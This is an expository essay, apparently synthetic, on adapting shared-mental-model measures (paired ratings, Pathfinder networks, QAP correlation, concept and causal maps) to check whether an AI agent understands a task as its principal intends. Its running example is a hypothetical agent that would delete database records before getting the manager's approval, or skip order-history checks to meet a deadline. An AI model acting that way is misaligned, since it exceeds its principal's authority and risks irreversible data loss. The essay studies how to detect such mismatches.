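# Testing whether an AI understands a task as its principal does, with methods from shared mental model research

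## What would it mean for an AI and the person it works for to share a mental model?

A shared mental model is the overlap between what the members of a team understand about their task and about each other. Psychologists have studied the idea since about 1990, in aircrews, infantry sections and pairs of students at flight simulators. They have developed methods for drawing out each member's understanding of the task and scoring how far the members agree. The question of how far understanding is shared now also arises for an AI agent (a program that carries out work in many steps with little supervision) and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for and whose intentions set the standard for the task. If the team methods carry over to this pair, a principal could find out before the work starts whether the agent understands the task correctly.

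Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records from a company database. The task consists of five concepts: delete the duplicates (D), get the manager's approval (A), back up the database (B), check the order histories (O) and finish by Friday (F). The manager wants to see the list of records and approve it before the agent deletes anything, but the agent thinks approval means sign-off on the finished work. The instruction is consistent with both interpretations. The manager and the agent could each list the same five concepts, and both would say yes if asked whether the job needs approval, so they would not discover the difference until the agent had deleted the records.

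### Mental models, alone and shared

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, noticed that many researchers used the phrase "mental model" but few defined it. They proposed defining it by function, as the mechanism that lets a person describe what a system is for and what form it has, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They worried that the term would otherwise come to mean "knowledge" in general, and they admitted that their definition only partly prevents this. Still, the definition ties the knowledge to a use, so the manager's mental model of the clean-up is the part of the manager's knowledge that yields predictions such as "if we delete the older record, its order history goes with it".

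Mental models are simplified, and wrong in places. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, repeats an example from the psychologist Donald Norman: people press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to, which works even though they understand the calculator poorly. The review also separates a mental model from situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of the facts at a given moment. Knowing that a backup must come before a deletion is part of a mental model, while knowing that last night's backup failed is situation awareness. A test given before deployment can measure only the mental model, because the situation does not exist yet.

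*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) recounts that Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the concept of a mental model from individuals to teams in 1990, to explain how some expert teams coordinate smoothly with hardly any talk. The standard statement is a chapter by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. It argues that members who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict what a colleague will need and supply it without a discussion, which matters most when there is no time for one. How well the evidence supports this is discussed later. An agent and its principal also work with little talk, but this is because the principal gives brief instructions and then turns to other work.

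Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors proposed that an effective team shares four models. The descriptions below follow *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006). The last column applies them to the database.

| Model | What it covers | In the database example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies, conditions | Which steps the clean-up needs, and in what order |
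| Equipment | The technology the team works with | Whether the database can restore a deleted record |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms, patterns of communication | Who approves what, and when the agent must stop and wait |
| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | That the manager knows the large accounts well and the small ones hardly at all |

Later researchers mostly work with two models. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) combines the task and equipment models into a taskwork model, the understanding of the job to be done. It combines the other two into a teamwork model, the understanding of who does what and how members work together. The misunderstanding about approval involves both taskwork, because it concerns the order of two steps, and teamwork, because it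 concerns who has the authority to release a deletion. A test that covered only one might therefore miss it.

Teammates can share a mental model without knowing all the same things. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but should know when its display lacks a crucial piece of flight information, in order to pass that information to the officer. Similarly, the manager doesn't need to know the agent's database queries, as long as both have the same understanding of when the agent may run them.

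Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, defined this formally for artificial agents. Their definition depends on a set of questions Q, which the researcher chooses to fit the purpose. A group shares a model M to the extent θ if every member has a model that covers all the subjects M covers and agrees with M's answers at least to the extent θ. For a model with several components, they suggest a weighted sum of each component's sharedness, with weights that are proportional to relevance and add up to 1.

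The weights matter a good deal. Suppose the AI and the principal answer twenty equally weighted questions about the clean-up and agree on nineteen. If agreement means the proportion of matching answers, θ is 0.95, yet the one mismatch could be whether deletion waits for approval. Giving that question more weight lowers the score, but in any average, agreement elsewhere can make up for the miss. That is unacceptable for some relations, such as "A before D" in this example, so it makes sense for the principal to mark these in advance as critical relations, which the AI must get right whatever the total.

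### The three steps of a measurement

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus divide measuring a shared mental model into three steps: eliciting it, representing its structure, and comparing it across members. Studies that rely on plain rating scales don't represent structure.

The first step is elicitation, which is any procedure that gets someone to express the content of their mental model. The researcher analyses the task, chooses its essential concepts and presents them to each team member. In a similarity rating, the member gives each pair of concepts a number for how closely they are related. In a concept map, the member arranges the concepts, for instance in the order that things should happen. In a card sort, the member groups cards that belong together into piles. Questionnaires with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" are also common.

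Next, the researcher represents the structure of the elicited knowledge, because a mental model is organised and a list of its contents is incomplete. From similarity ratings, a researcher can compute a Pathfinder network, which keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect path between them is shorter. A concept map already has a structure, often a sequence, but the questionnaire has none. If manager and agent both mark approval as "very important", the researcher learns how much weight each gives it, but not how each relates it to deletion.

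The last step is to compare the members' models, which the literature calls the representation of emergence. The comparison might measure how many links two networks share or how closely two sets of ratings correlate. The result is usually a single number for the degree of agreement. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compare it to the strength of an organisation's climate, as opposed to its type, because it reflects how similarly people see things but not what they see.

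Resick, Murase and colleagues, in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, list the choice of content as a separate feature of the measurement. This makes sense because researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, as *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out. If A had been missing from the list of concepts, no method would have shown that the manager and the agent disagreed about it. The review adds that questions can change the model they are meant to measure, by drawing attention to something the person had not considered. With an AI agent this effect could be quite direct, because the question "Should the deletion wait for approval?" becomes part of the text the agent works from. An agent that would have deleted first may now wait, which is good for the manager but means the test hasn't measured what the agent would have done without the question.

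### Agreement, correctness and the principal

In this literature, similarity is how closely two people's models agree, and accuracy is how closely one model agrees with a standard, such as an expert's model. A team's models can be similar without being accurate. Lim and Klein describe team members who share a misguided idea of the priorities. They have few conflicts and coordinate well, but they pursue something other than the main goal.

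Measuring the accuracy of a mental model requires a standard to compare it with. The standard can be a theoretically ideal model of the task, which may be hard to derive, or a trained expert's model. Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces and used the average of three army captains' ratings as their standard. The captains' own models had an average similarity of 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork, where 1 would mean identical models. The researchers reasonably treated this as high agreement, but their standard was still a compromise among captains whose models differed.

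When an agent works for a manager, the manager's mental model is the standard for goals and priorities, whereas neither model is the standard when two teammates of equal standing disagree. The manager decides whether the Friday deadline matters more than a thorough check of the order histories and whether deletion waits for approval, so an agent whose model differs on either point is wrong for that reason alone. On goals and priorities, measuring how similar the agent's model is to the principal's therefore also measures its accuracy.

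On matters of fact, a mental model can be similar to the principal's without being accurate. The manager may believe that the database keeps deleted records for thirty days when it erases them at once, or that two accounts under one name belong to one customer when they belong to a father and son. An agent that shared these beliefs would score well on similarity and do damage. Its model has to be checked against the database itself, or with somebody who knows it. The principal may also be the one who has to learn. As the 2022 review notes, when an AI's behaviour is fixed, the human has a correct set of expectations to adopt. For example, if the agent's deletion tool has no undo, a manager who expects one has to correct that expectation.

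Anyone who designs a test for this pair has to sort the questions into matters of fact and matters of priority before scoring them, but some questions involve both. "Back up before deleting" depends partly on whether anyone can reverse a deletion and partly on how much risk of loss the manager will accept to finish by Friday. A mismatch on it does not by itself show whether the agent or the manager should change their answer. The principal may also have no view. A manager who never thought about being away on Thursday has not decided whether the agent should miss the deadline or proceed without approval, and until the manager decides, there is no answer to compare the agent's with.

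### What an AI can be said to understand

The agent's "mental model" has so far been a figure of speech. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues give it a usable meaning in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Microsoft Research, November 2026). When they say an agent understands some part of the work, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context, and they make no claim about humanlike comprehension. They distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of actions.

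This operational sense is enough for the purpose, provided it also includes the agent's answers. For the database agent, the evidence could be a stored plan that puts "delete" before "request approval", its answer when asked when approval is due, or a delete command it issued with no approval on file. These pieces of evidence may not agree with each other.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) noted that an AI could not easily fill in a rating survey or take part in an interview, and found no study that had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. Agents built on language models now answer surveys and interview questions on request, but it is still hard to know whether their answers reflect whatever governs their actions. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) sets a stricter requirement than Lindley and colleagues do. It holds that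 assessing an AI's comprehension means exposing or approximating its internal representation of the task and its inferred model of what the human intends. The paper describes the central difficulty as translating high-dimensional internal states into a form that people can compare with a human mental model.

Research on coding agents has arrived at much the same question under the name of task alignment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that this research has neglected the people who use the agents, offer a formula. A user H gives an instruction q_H. The agent C interprets it, in its working environment, as an internal task specification z_C. The user had a specification z_H in mind. Task alignment is then

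G(H, C; q_H) = sim(z_H, z_C)

where "sim" is some measure of how similar two specifications are. (Their text speaks of a distance, but the formula gives a similarity, so higher is better.) For the measure they suggest cosine similarity, which compares specifications as vectors of numbers, or lexical overlap, which counts the words they have in common. Lexical overlap would fail on the database. "Back up, get approval, delete" and "back up, delete, get approval" consist of the same words, and a simple count would put their similarity at the maximum. Whatever fills the place of "sim" has to register order, at least for tasks where order is what can go wrong.

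The larger gap is that the formula takes both specifications as given. Wang and colleagues write only that z_H can come from human annotation, which means someone writes the intention down. But a manager who could write it all down unprompted would probably have put it in the instruction and avoided the misunderstanding. They define z_C as something the agent forms internally and give no procedure for extracting it.

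*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) replaces the single z_C with a belief spread over several possible specifications. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden.) The agent might assign 70% probability to sign-off afterwards and 30% to approval beforehand, and the paper's metrics track whether interaction with the user improves such a belief. This improves on a single specification because an unsure agent has a reason to ask before it deletes anything. But judging whether the belief has improved still requires a known right answer, so we still need a way to obtain z_H.

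Team researchers face the same two unknowns whenever they compare two people. They address them through elicitation, in which they give each person the same concepts separately and ask them to show how the concepts are related.

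## How do similarity ratings reveal the way someone organises a task?

A single similarity rating is hard to interpret because a researcher doesn't know what a 7 means to that rater. But once the manager has rated every pair of concepts, the researcher can see which ones the manager groups together or keeps apart, and can compare the whole pattern with the agent's.

### From the task to a grid of ratings

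The concepts come from a task analysis, which breaks the task into steps and decisions, usually with help from experts. For university courses, Johnson and Goldsmith (1992), in *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill*, listed candidates from textbook glossaries and indexes, asked the instructor what was missing, and then chose a sample, usually of 24 concepts. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* took eight concepts for a flight-combat game, including "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", from three experienced players and the game's documentation. It notes that raters who supply their own concepts may give a more realistic picture of what they think, but they will choose different concepts, which makes the raters difficult to compare. It is harder to decide who should choose the concepts for a test of an AI, because the principal may not know what the AI has misunderstood.

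With n concepts there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to rate, so 5 concepts make 10 pairs, 14 make 91 and 24 make 276. Most of Johnson and Goldsmith's students took about 45 minutes to rate 276 pairs. The researchers put the practical limit for one sitting at roughly 30 concepts, or 435 pairs. In a course on experimental design, the correlation between students' ratings and their course performance rose from 0.15 with 5 concepts to 0.74 with 30. The five-concept database example therefore keeps the arithmetic simple but is much too small for a real test. An AI agent will not get tired of rating pairs, so the limit is the patience of the principal, who has to rate the same pairs.

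The scale often runs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). "Related" is deliberately vague. In Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith (2010), *Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge*, participants are told that terms can be related by category, by use or even by time, with "bird" and "nest" as an example of a closely related pair. They are also told to give their first impressions and spend no more than 10 to 15 seconds on each pair. Johnson and Goldsmith found that quick judgements may be more reliable and valid than unhurried ones, and note that the method does not require people to have conscious access to everything they know.

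Lim and Klein included "The team is highly effective" among the 14 statements that their soldiers rated for each model, so the ratings also recorded how closely each soldier connected the other statements with success. The manager could similarly add "the clean-up went well" to the list and see whether the agent connects it more closely with approval or with the deadline.

A grid of ratings can also be meaningless. The manual for the standard software, *Pathfinder 9.0*, describes a check for this called coherence, which assumes that two closely related concepts should have similar ratings with everything else. The software uses this assumption to predict how related each pair is, then correlates its predictions with the person's ratings. A value below about 0.20 suggests that the rater did not take the task seriously or that somebody entered the data in the wrong order. The check would catch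 an agent that answered at random, but not one whose picture of the job was consistent and mistaken.

Here are the manager's and the agent's ratings for the database clean-up.

| Pair | Manager | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DA: delete, approval | 7 | 2 |
| DB: delete, backup | 6 | 6 |
| OB: order histories, backup | 5 | 5 |
| DO: delete, order histories | 4 | 3 |
| OA: order histories, approval | 3 | 1 |
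| AB: approval, backup | 3 | 2 |
| DF: delete, Friday | 2 | 7 |
| FA: Friday, approval | 1 | 4 |
| FB: Friday, backup | 1 | 3 |
| FO: Friday, order histories | 1 | 1 |

The manager connects deletion most closely with approval and hardly connects the deadline with anything. The agent connects deletion with the deadline, and connects approval more closely with the deadline than with deletion. We would expect roughly this pattern from an agent that thinks approval means sign-off on the finished work.

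### Correlating the two grids

The simplest way to compare the grids is to correlate the two columns of numbers. The manager's mean rating is 3.3 and the agent's is 3.4. For each pair, take the manager's distance from 3.3 and the agent's distance from 3.4, and multiply them. The ten products add up to 5.8. The squared distances add up to 42.1 for the manager and 38.4 for the agent, so the correlation is

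5.8 / √(42.1 × 38.4) = 0.14

where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The correlation ignores the general level of the ratings. If one rater gave every pair a number exactly one point higher than the other did, it would still be 1.

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but the cells of a grid are not independent. For example, a manager who thinks the deadline hardly matters will give low ratings to all four pairs that include it. Researchers therefore use a permutation test called the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP). They leave one grid as it is, shuffle the names of the concepts on the other, and recompute the correlation. Shuffling names moves whole rows and columns together, which preserves the dependence between cells. They then count how often the shuffled grids produce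 a correlation at least as high as the original one.

With five concepts there are only 120 ways to assign the names, so a program can check them all. In 45 of them, including the actual one, the correlation is at least 0.14. The p-value is therefore 0.375, which means that agreement this strong between manager and agent would often arise by chance. (With 14 or 24 concepts there are far too many arrangements to list, so the program draws a random sample.) Swapping "approval" and "Friday" on the agent's grid gives the highest correlation of the 120, 0.82. This suggests that the agent relates the deadline to the rest of the job roughly as the manager relates approval to it. QAP isn't designed for this kind of diagnosis, but it happens to find the problem here.

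*Evaluating shared mental model measures* points out that the "QAP correlation", which some papers present as a special statistic, is the ordinary Pearson correlation, and that the QAP procedure adds only a significance test. A significant result would be weak reassurance for the manager, because it would mean only that the two grids agree more than shuffled ones do, not that they agree closely enough to let the agent start.

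### Pathfinder networks

A correlation treats every pair of concepts equally, whereas Pathfinder is meant to find the few relations that connect the rest. In *Network Structures in Proximity Data*, Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989) start from a network in which a link of some length directly joins every pair of concepts. Close concepts have short links, so a rating on the 1 to 7 scale has to be reversed, for example by subtracting it from 8. Pathfinder then removes a direct link if an indirect path between the same two concepts is shorter, and keeps it if the lengths are equal.

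Two parameters fix what "shorter" means. The parameter r determines the length of a path whose links have lengths w₁, w₂, …, wₖ:

length = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r)

When r = 1, the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its links. As r increases, the longest link counts for more, and when r is infinite, the path is as long as its longest link. In terms of ratings, the path is then as strong as its lowest-rated link. The parameter q is the largest number of links a path may have. Its maximum, n−1 for n concepts, in effect sets no limit. Raising either parameter can remove links from the network but never add them. For 25 everyday concepts that students had rated, Schvaneveldt and colleagues got 119 links with r = 1 and q = 2, and 25 with r infinite and q = 24.

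For ratings, r should be infinite. Adding lengths, as r = 1 does, is justified only if the ratings are on a scale with a true zero, whereas a rating of 6 probably means only "more related than 5". In the manager's grid with r = 1, nine of the ten links survive if lengths are 8 minus the rating, but seven survive if they are 7 minus the rating, which is just as defensible. With r infinite, only the order of the ratings matters, so both formulas give the same network. Lim and Klein illustrate the rule by adding lengths, which is easier to follow, but the default in *Pathfinder 9.0* is r infinite and q = n−1.

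With these settings, the manager's network keeps the links DA (7), DB (6), OB (5) and DF (2). DA, DB and OB stay because every indirect path between the same concepts includes a weaker link. DO (4) goes because the path from deletion through backup to the order histories has a weakest link of 5. OA (3) goes because the path O–B–D–A also has a weakest link of 5, and AB (3) goes because A–D–B has a weakest link of 6. DF stays despite its low rating because every other path from Friday starts with a link rated 1. Those links, FA, FB and FO, go because the paths through DF have a weakest link of 2.

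In the agent's grid, the links DF (7), DB (6), OB (5) and FA (4) stay. Each of the other six is removed because a longer path connects the same two items through links that are all rated higher. DA (2), for example, is removed because the weakest link in D–F–A is 4. DO (3) is removed because of D–B–O, FB (3) because of F–D–B, and AB (2) because of A–F–D–B. The two links rated 1 are removed for the same reason. The remaining links form a single chain, O–B–D–F–A, in which the path from approval (A) to deletion (D) goes through the deadline (F).

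One of two common ways to score the overlap is to divide the number of links the networks share by the number of distinct links across both. These networks share three links (DB, OB and DF) and have five distinct links between them, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.60. Lim and Klein write this formula as X/(T−X), where X is the number of shared links and T is the sum of the two networks' link counts, which here gives 3/(8−3).

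The other is the closeness index C, which Resick and colleagues used. For each concept, it divides the number of neighbours (directly linked concepts) that the two networks share by the number of distinct neighbours across both networks, then averages the results over all concepts.

| Concept | Manager's neighbours | Agent's neighbours | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D (delete) | A, B, F | B, F | 2/3 |
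| A (approval) | D | F | 0 |
| B (backup) | D, O | D, O | 1 |
| O (order histories) | B | B | 1 |
| F (Friday) | D | D, A | 1/2 |

The overlaps add up to 3.17, and a fifth of that is 0.63.

Small networks can overlap a lot by luck, so the software reports the probability of sharing at least as many links by chance. If every set of four links out of ten were equally likely, two such networks would share three or more about 12% of the time (25 cases out of 210). By that standard, a similarity of 0.60 isn't strong evidence that the manager and the agent agree.

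Besides a score, the networks mainly add a picture of the ratings that someone can inspect. Schvaneveldt and colleagues compared psychology undergraduates with biology graduate students on the same 25 concepts. The undergraduates' network had 28 links and the graduate students' had 27, with 14 in common, which is a similarity of 0.34. The networks also show one of the differences behind that score. The undergraduates linked "mammal" only to "animal", while the graduate students linked it to deer, dog, bat, hair and blood.

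### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling turns ratings into a map by placing the concepts as points in a space of a few dimensions, with closely related concepts near each other and unrelated ones far apart. The researcher then tries to work out what the dimensions mean. To compare two people's maps, researchers have to use the distances between points, because rotating or reflecting a map changes the points' coordinates but not those distances.

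The method is older than Pathfinder in this field. Johnson and Goldsmith describe a 1975 study by Fenker, who compared students' maps with one based on the average ratings of eight experts. Closeness to the experts' map correlated with grades at 0.54 in a design course and 0.61 in a measurement course. Rentsch and Klimoski (2001) applied multidimensional scaling to the paired ratings of 315 people in 41 real teams, and found that agreement within a team about teamwork was significantly related to its effectiveness.

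The maps have a serious weakness for testing specific relations, though. Each point's position has to fit all its distances at once, so some pairs end up closer together or farther apart than their ratings imply. For the 25 everyday concepts, Schvaneveldt and colleagues judged that three dimensions fitted best: plants to animals, things to properties, and colourless to colourful. They could not easily have got this summary of how students think about nature from a network. But the map put "chicken" far from "feathers" and close to "bat", although the students had rated chicken and feathers as much more closely related. Pathfinder linked chicken to feathers even in its sparsest network. Scaling shows the general layout well, but networks are better for particular pairs. The manager needs to know about one pair, approval and deletion, so a map is the wrong choice here.

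### How an average can hide the link that matters

The same ten ratings from each side give a correlation of 0.14, a link similarity of 0.60 and a C of 0.63. If the manager had set a pass mark of 0.5 beforehand, the agent would fail on the correlation and pass on the other two measures.

The link between deletion and Friday partly explains the gap. It counts as shared, even though the manager rated the pair 2 and the agent rated it 7. Pathfinder kept the link in the manager's network only because Friday had to be attached somewhere. The difference between the two ratings affects the correlation but not the network scores.

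The gap between the indices is usually smaller than this. Lim and Klein computed both scores for 74 pairs of soldiers, and the link similarities correlated 0.88 with the QAP correlations. In the one team whose scores they print in full, every pair with a correlation below 0.2 also had a link similarity below 0.25. So with 14 concepts the indices mostly rank pairs of people in the same order, and the database example, with its five concepts, exaggerates the disagreement. But two soldiers in that team had a correlation of 0.69 and a link similarity of 0.43, so a pass mark chosen for one index can't be used for another.

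All of these scores share a more serious problem, which also came up earlier with the twenty equally weighted questions. A second agent might have the network DA, DB, OB and FO, which differs from the manager's only in linking the deadline to the order histories instead of to deletion. This agent gets the same scores as the first, with three of five links shared with the manager and a C of 0.63, but it has kept the link between approval and deletion that the first agent has lost. Most managers might trust the second agent with the database but not the first.

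Trumpower and colleagues make the same point about students. They imagine two students who each lack a different one of the seven links in their teacher's network. Both score 6/7, or 0.86, but they can be expected to make mistakes in different kinds of experiment. To test whether particular links predict performance on particular kinds of problem, they taught 35 undergraduates a programming language, collected their ratings and set two types of problem. Two subsets of links predicted performance on the two types differently. They also describe an experiment by Dayton, Durso and Shepard with a riddle in which a man asks a bartender for water, has a shotgun pointed at him and says thank you. The answer is that he had hiccups. People who solved it linked "surprise" with "shotgun" and "remedy" with "glass of water", and people who didn't solve it lacked these links. This is weaker evidence than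 the programming study because people gave the ratings after attempting the riddle, so solving it may have produced the links.

When checking the critical relations, the manager needs to look at the raw ratings as well as the network, because Pathfinder can drop a link that the rater thinks is strong. For example, if someone rated DB and AB at 7 and DA at 6, Pathfinder would drop DA because the path through backup is stronger. For the agent's missing link, the rating is 2 where the manager's is 7, so no further statistics are needed.

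### Ratings at the flight simulator

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* did the most to establish paired ratings in team research. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues had 56 two-person teams of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation on a PC. Each student separately filled in two grids of paired comparisons, one for the task and one for the team. The researchers used QAP correlation to score how similar the two teammates' grids were, then related the scores to how the teams worked together and how well they did on the missions.

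Similarity on both models was associated with better team process afterwards (coordination, cooperation and communication), which was in turn associated with better performance. The direct relationship between similarity and performance was not significant, as Lim and Klein report, and the researchers concluded that process fully mediated the effect, meaning that similar mental models seemed to help performance only by improving teamwork.

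That study tested 56 pairs of students, and the result changed somewhat when Mathieu and others repeated the work with 70 teams on a flight simulator. In *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models* (2005), process only partly mediated the effect of shared task models. Shared team models had no significant linear relationship with process or performance, but they helped when they were also of high quality by experts' standards. Together, the two studies support the task ratings better than the team ratings.

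It is unclear how much of this applies to an agent and its principal. In the 2000 study, the benefit of similar ratings came through two people coordinating minute by minute. The manager gives one instruction and leaves, so there is very little team process for a shared model to improve. A shared model might still help more directly, if it leads the agent to make the choices the manager would have made. The flight simulations did not test that, because both teammates were at the controls.

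### What relatedness cannot express

The agent in the example revealed its different understanding of the task by rating approval and deletion at 2, but another agent could misunderstand approval without its ratings showing it. An agent that takes approval to mean sign-off on the finished deletion could reasonably see the two as closely related and rate them 7. If its other ratings also matched the manager's, the correlation, the link similarity and C would all be 1, yet the agent would delete the records before asking for approval.

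A relatedness rating has no direction, so "approval, then deletion" and "deletion, then approval" get the same number. Lim and Klein acknowledge a version of this problem in their own networks, where links represent relatedness and not cause. They suggest that measures of causal relationships might predict performance better.

*Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) divides knowledge of a task into declarative knowledge (facts, concepts and relations), procedural knowledge (steps and sequences) and strategic knowledge (overall strategies and when they apply), and argues that a measure has to suit the kind of knowledge it is meant to capture. Relatedness ratings suit declarative knowledge, but the manager's worry about approval mostly concerns procedural knowledge.

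To add direction to the ratings, the researcher can ask how important it is that one concept comes before another, rather than how closely the two are related. The researcher then asks about the reverse order, so five concepts need 20 ratings instead of 10. Pathfinder can handle ratings that differ by direction, and *Pathfinder 9.0* draws arrows instead of lines when they do. In causal mapping, a related technique, the researcher asks whether one concept influences another, whether the influence is positive or negative, and how strong it is. This comes closer to what the manager needs, although influence is not the same as order, since a backup should come before a deletion but doesn't cause it.

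Priorities are even harder to infer from similarity ratings. The manager and the agent both rated the deadline and the order histories at 1. But if the agent had checked only half of the histories by Friday afternoon, the manager would want it to finish checking and miss the deadline, while the agent might skip the remaining checks to finish on time. The ratings don't show this disagreement because neither side was considering a situation where the two goals conflict. A high rating would have been no clearer, since it could mean either that the check has to be done by Friday or that it threatens the deadline. To find out which goal the agent would sacrifice, the manager has to describe that situation and ask.

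## What do concept maps and card sorts show that ratings do not?

When an agent rates approval and deletion as highly related, the manager still doesn't know how it thinks they are connected. Dorsey and Foster ran into this problem in a 1996 study of people's knowledge of computers. According to Smith-Jentsch, Ricci and colleagues in *Shaping Mental Models of the Scenario-based Training Process*, novices and experts often had the same links in their Pathfinder networks. But the novices' concept maps, which had labels on the links, showed that they didn't understand how the concepts were related and had sometimes linked them for the wrong reasons.

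Someone who makes a concept map has to say what each link means, or which concept comes first. A card sort is less specific, because the person only decides which concepts belong together, but it's much quicker than rating every pair.

### Maps that people draw themselves

In a free concept map, the person writes concepts, draws lines between them and labels each line, so that two concepts and their label read as a short statement. *A Summary of Literature Pertaining to the Use of Concept* (2011) describes the usual layout, with the most general concepts at the top, more specific ones below, and cross-links between parts of the map. It recommends drawing the map to answer a particular "focus question", because people arrange the same knowledge differently depending on what they need it for.

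For the database clean-up, the focus question could be "What has to happen before a record disappears?" The manager might draw a line from approval to deletion and label it "must come before", while the agent labels the same line "confirms". Both could have rated the pair 7, so only the labels show the misunderstanding. The question "Who is involved in the clean-up?" might not have revealed it, because both maps could have shown only that the manager gives approval.

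Free maps are harder to score than ratings because somebody has to judge whether two labels mean the same thing. However, Schaffernicht and Firstenau compared concept maps with the diagrams of system dynamics, which model how quantities influence one another over time, and report that users of both have developed rigorous methods for comparing them. Research on shared mental models often uses a simpler kind of map, in which everyone gets the same concepts and the only link is "comes next".

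### Maps that put given concepts in order

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* used this simpler version. Each player of the flight-combat game put the same eight concepts in the order needed to complete the mission. Each order gave seven links, from each concept to the next, and two players' score was the number of links they shared. A shared link had to run in the same direction in both maps but could be anywhere in the sequence. If both players put "destroy enemy planes" straight after "avoid enemy fire", they shared that link even if one had the pair at the start and the other in the middle.

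In the database example, the manager's order is back up (B), check the order histories (O), get approval (A), delete (D), and finish by Friday (F). The agent's order is B, O, D, F, A, with approval last.

| | Links in the map |
| --- | --- |
| Manager | B→O, O→A, A→D, D→F |
| Agent | B→O, O→D, D→F, F→A |

The two maps share two of the four links, B→O and D→F. But the manager hardly needs this score to see the problem, because the agent has put approval last, after the deletion and the deadline. An ordered map would also catch the agent whose ratings match the manager's perfectly even though it takes approval to mean sign-off, because it would have to place approval in the order and would put it after deletion.

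The score is a poor guide to how much a disagreement matters. Suppose another agent would check the order histories before making the backup but otherwise follow the manager's order, giving O, B, A, D, F. The swap breaks both B→O and O→A, so this agent also shares two of four links with the manager. But it waits for approval before it deletes anything, and the manager probably doesn't care whether the backup or the check comes first.

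The score goes wrong because it counts only immediate neighbours. We could instead check whether the manager and the agent order each of the ten pairs of concepts the same way. The agent that deletes without approval then agrees with the manager on eight pairs, and the harmless one agrees on nine. This ranks the agents correctly, but a difference of one pair is far too small for what is at stake. If the manager has marked "A before D" as a critical relation, it's better to check in the agent's ordered map whether A comes before D.

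An ordered map can also impose an order that doesn't exist. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* makes this point about pilots, who may do several things at once. The backup and the check of the order histories could also run at the same time, in which case neither sequence is wrong. "Finish by Friday" is a deadline rather than a step, and it fits into the sequence only if we read it as the time the work is due.

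Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, used concept maps in an experiment with 237 undergraduates, who formed 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation. The researchers varied the leaders' briefings, the training in how to interact as a team, and whether the environment was routine or novel. Both briefings and training affected the members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models predicted performance more strongly in the novel environment than in the routine one.

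The result about briefings is encouraging for the manager, because an instruction to the agent is a kind of briefing. The result about novelty also fits the database example. An agent can get through a routine clean-up by doing what people usually do, but when it finds two accounts under one name with different addresses, it needs to know what the manager is trying to achieve. However, the researchers controlled the briefings and the training, not the mental models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a briefing changes how people understand a task, but weaker evidence that the better understanding caused the better performance. Some of the benefit also came through communication, as in the flight simulator study, and communication plays little part when an agent works alone.

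### Causal maps

Causal maps record what a person believes affects what, not just what comes first. Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed ways to measure how much two such maps differ, which could be used to compare two people or track how one person's beliefs change.

In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, each player filled in a grid with a number from −3 to +3 for every ordered pair of concepts. A −3 meant that the first concept greatly decreases the second, 0 that it leaves it unchanged, and +3 that it greatly increases it. The researchers compared two players' grids with a formula from Langfield-Smith and Wirth, the distance ratio:

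distance ratio = (sum of the absolute differences between matching cells) / (largest possible sum)

Two answers can differ by at most 6, and eight concepts make 56 ordered pairs, so the largest possible sum is 6 × 56 = 336. The ratio runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that are as different as possible, so a higher ratio means less similarity.

The sign in a causal map helps with the order histories and the deadline, where a high relatedness rating would be ambiguous. An agent that sees a conflict would enter a negative number, because checking more histories makes it less likely to finish on time. If the manager also enters a negative number, they agree that the two goals compete. The map still doesn't show which goal the agent would give up.

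The distance ratio penalizes disagreement even less than the other scores do. With five concepts there are 20 cells, so the largest possible sum of differences is 120. Suppose the manager enters +3 for the effect of approval on deletion, because approval releases the deletion, and 0 for the effect of deletion on approval. The agent enters 0 and +3, because it believes the finished deletion leads to the sign-off. If they agree on everything else, the distance ratio is 6/120 = 0.05, which looks like almost perfect agreement even though the agent has the critical relation backwards.

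A ratio of 1 is also very unlikely in practice, because one person would have to answer −3 and the other +3 in every cell. Two people who filled in their grids at random, with all seven answers equally likely, would average about 0.38. A manager who saw a ratio of 0.38 might conclude that the agent understood most of the task, when it had done no better than guessing.

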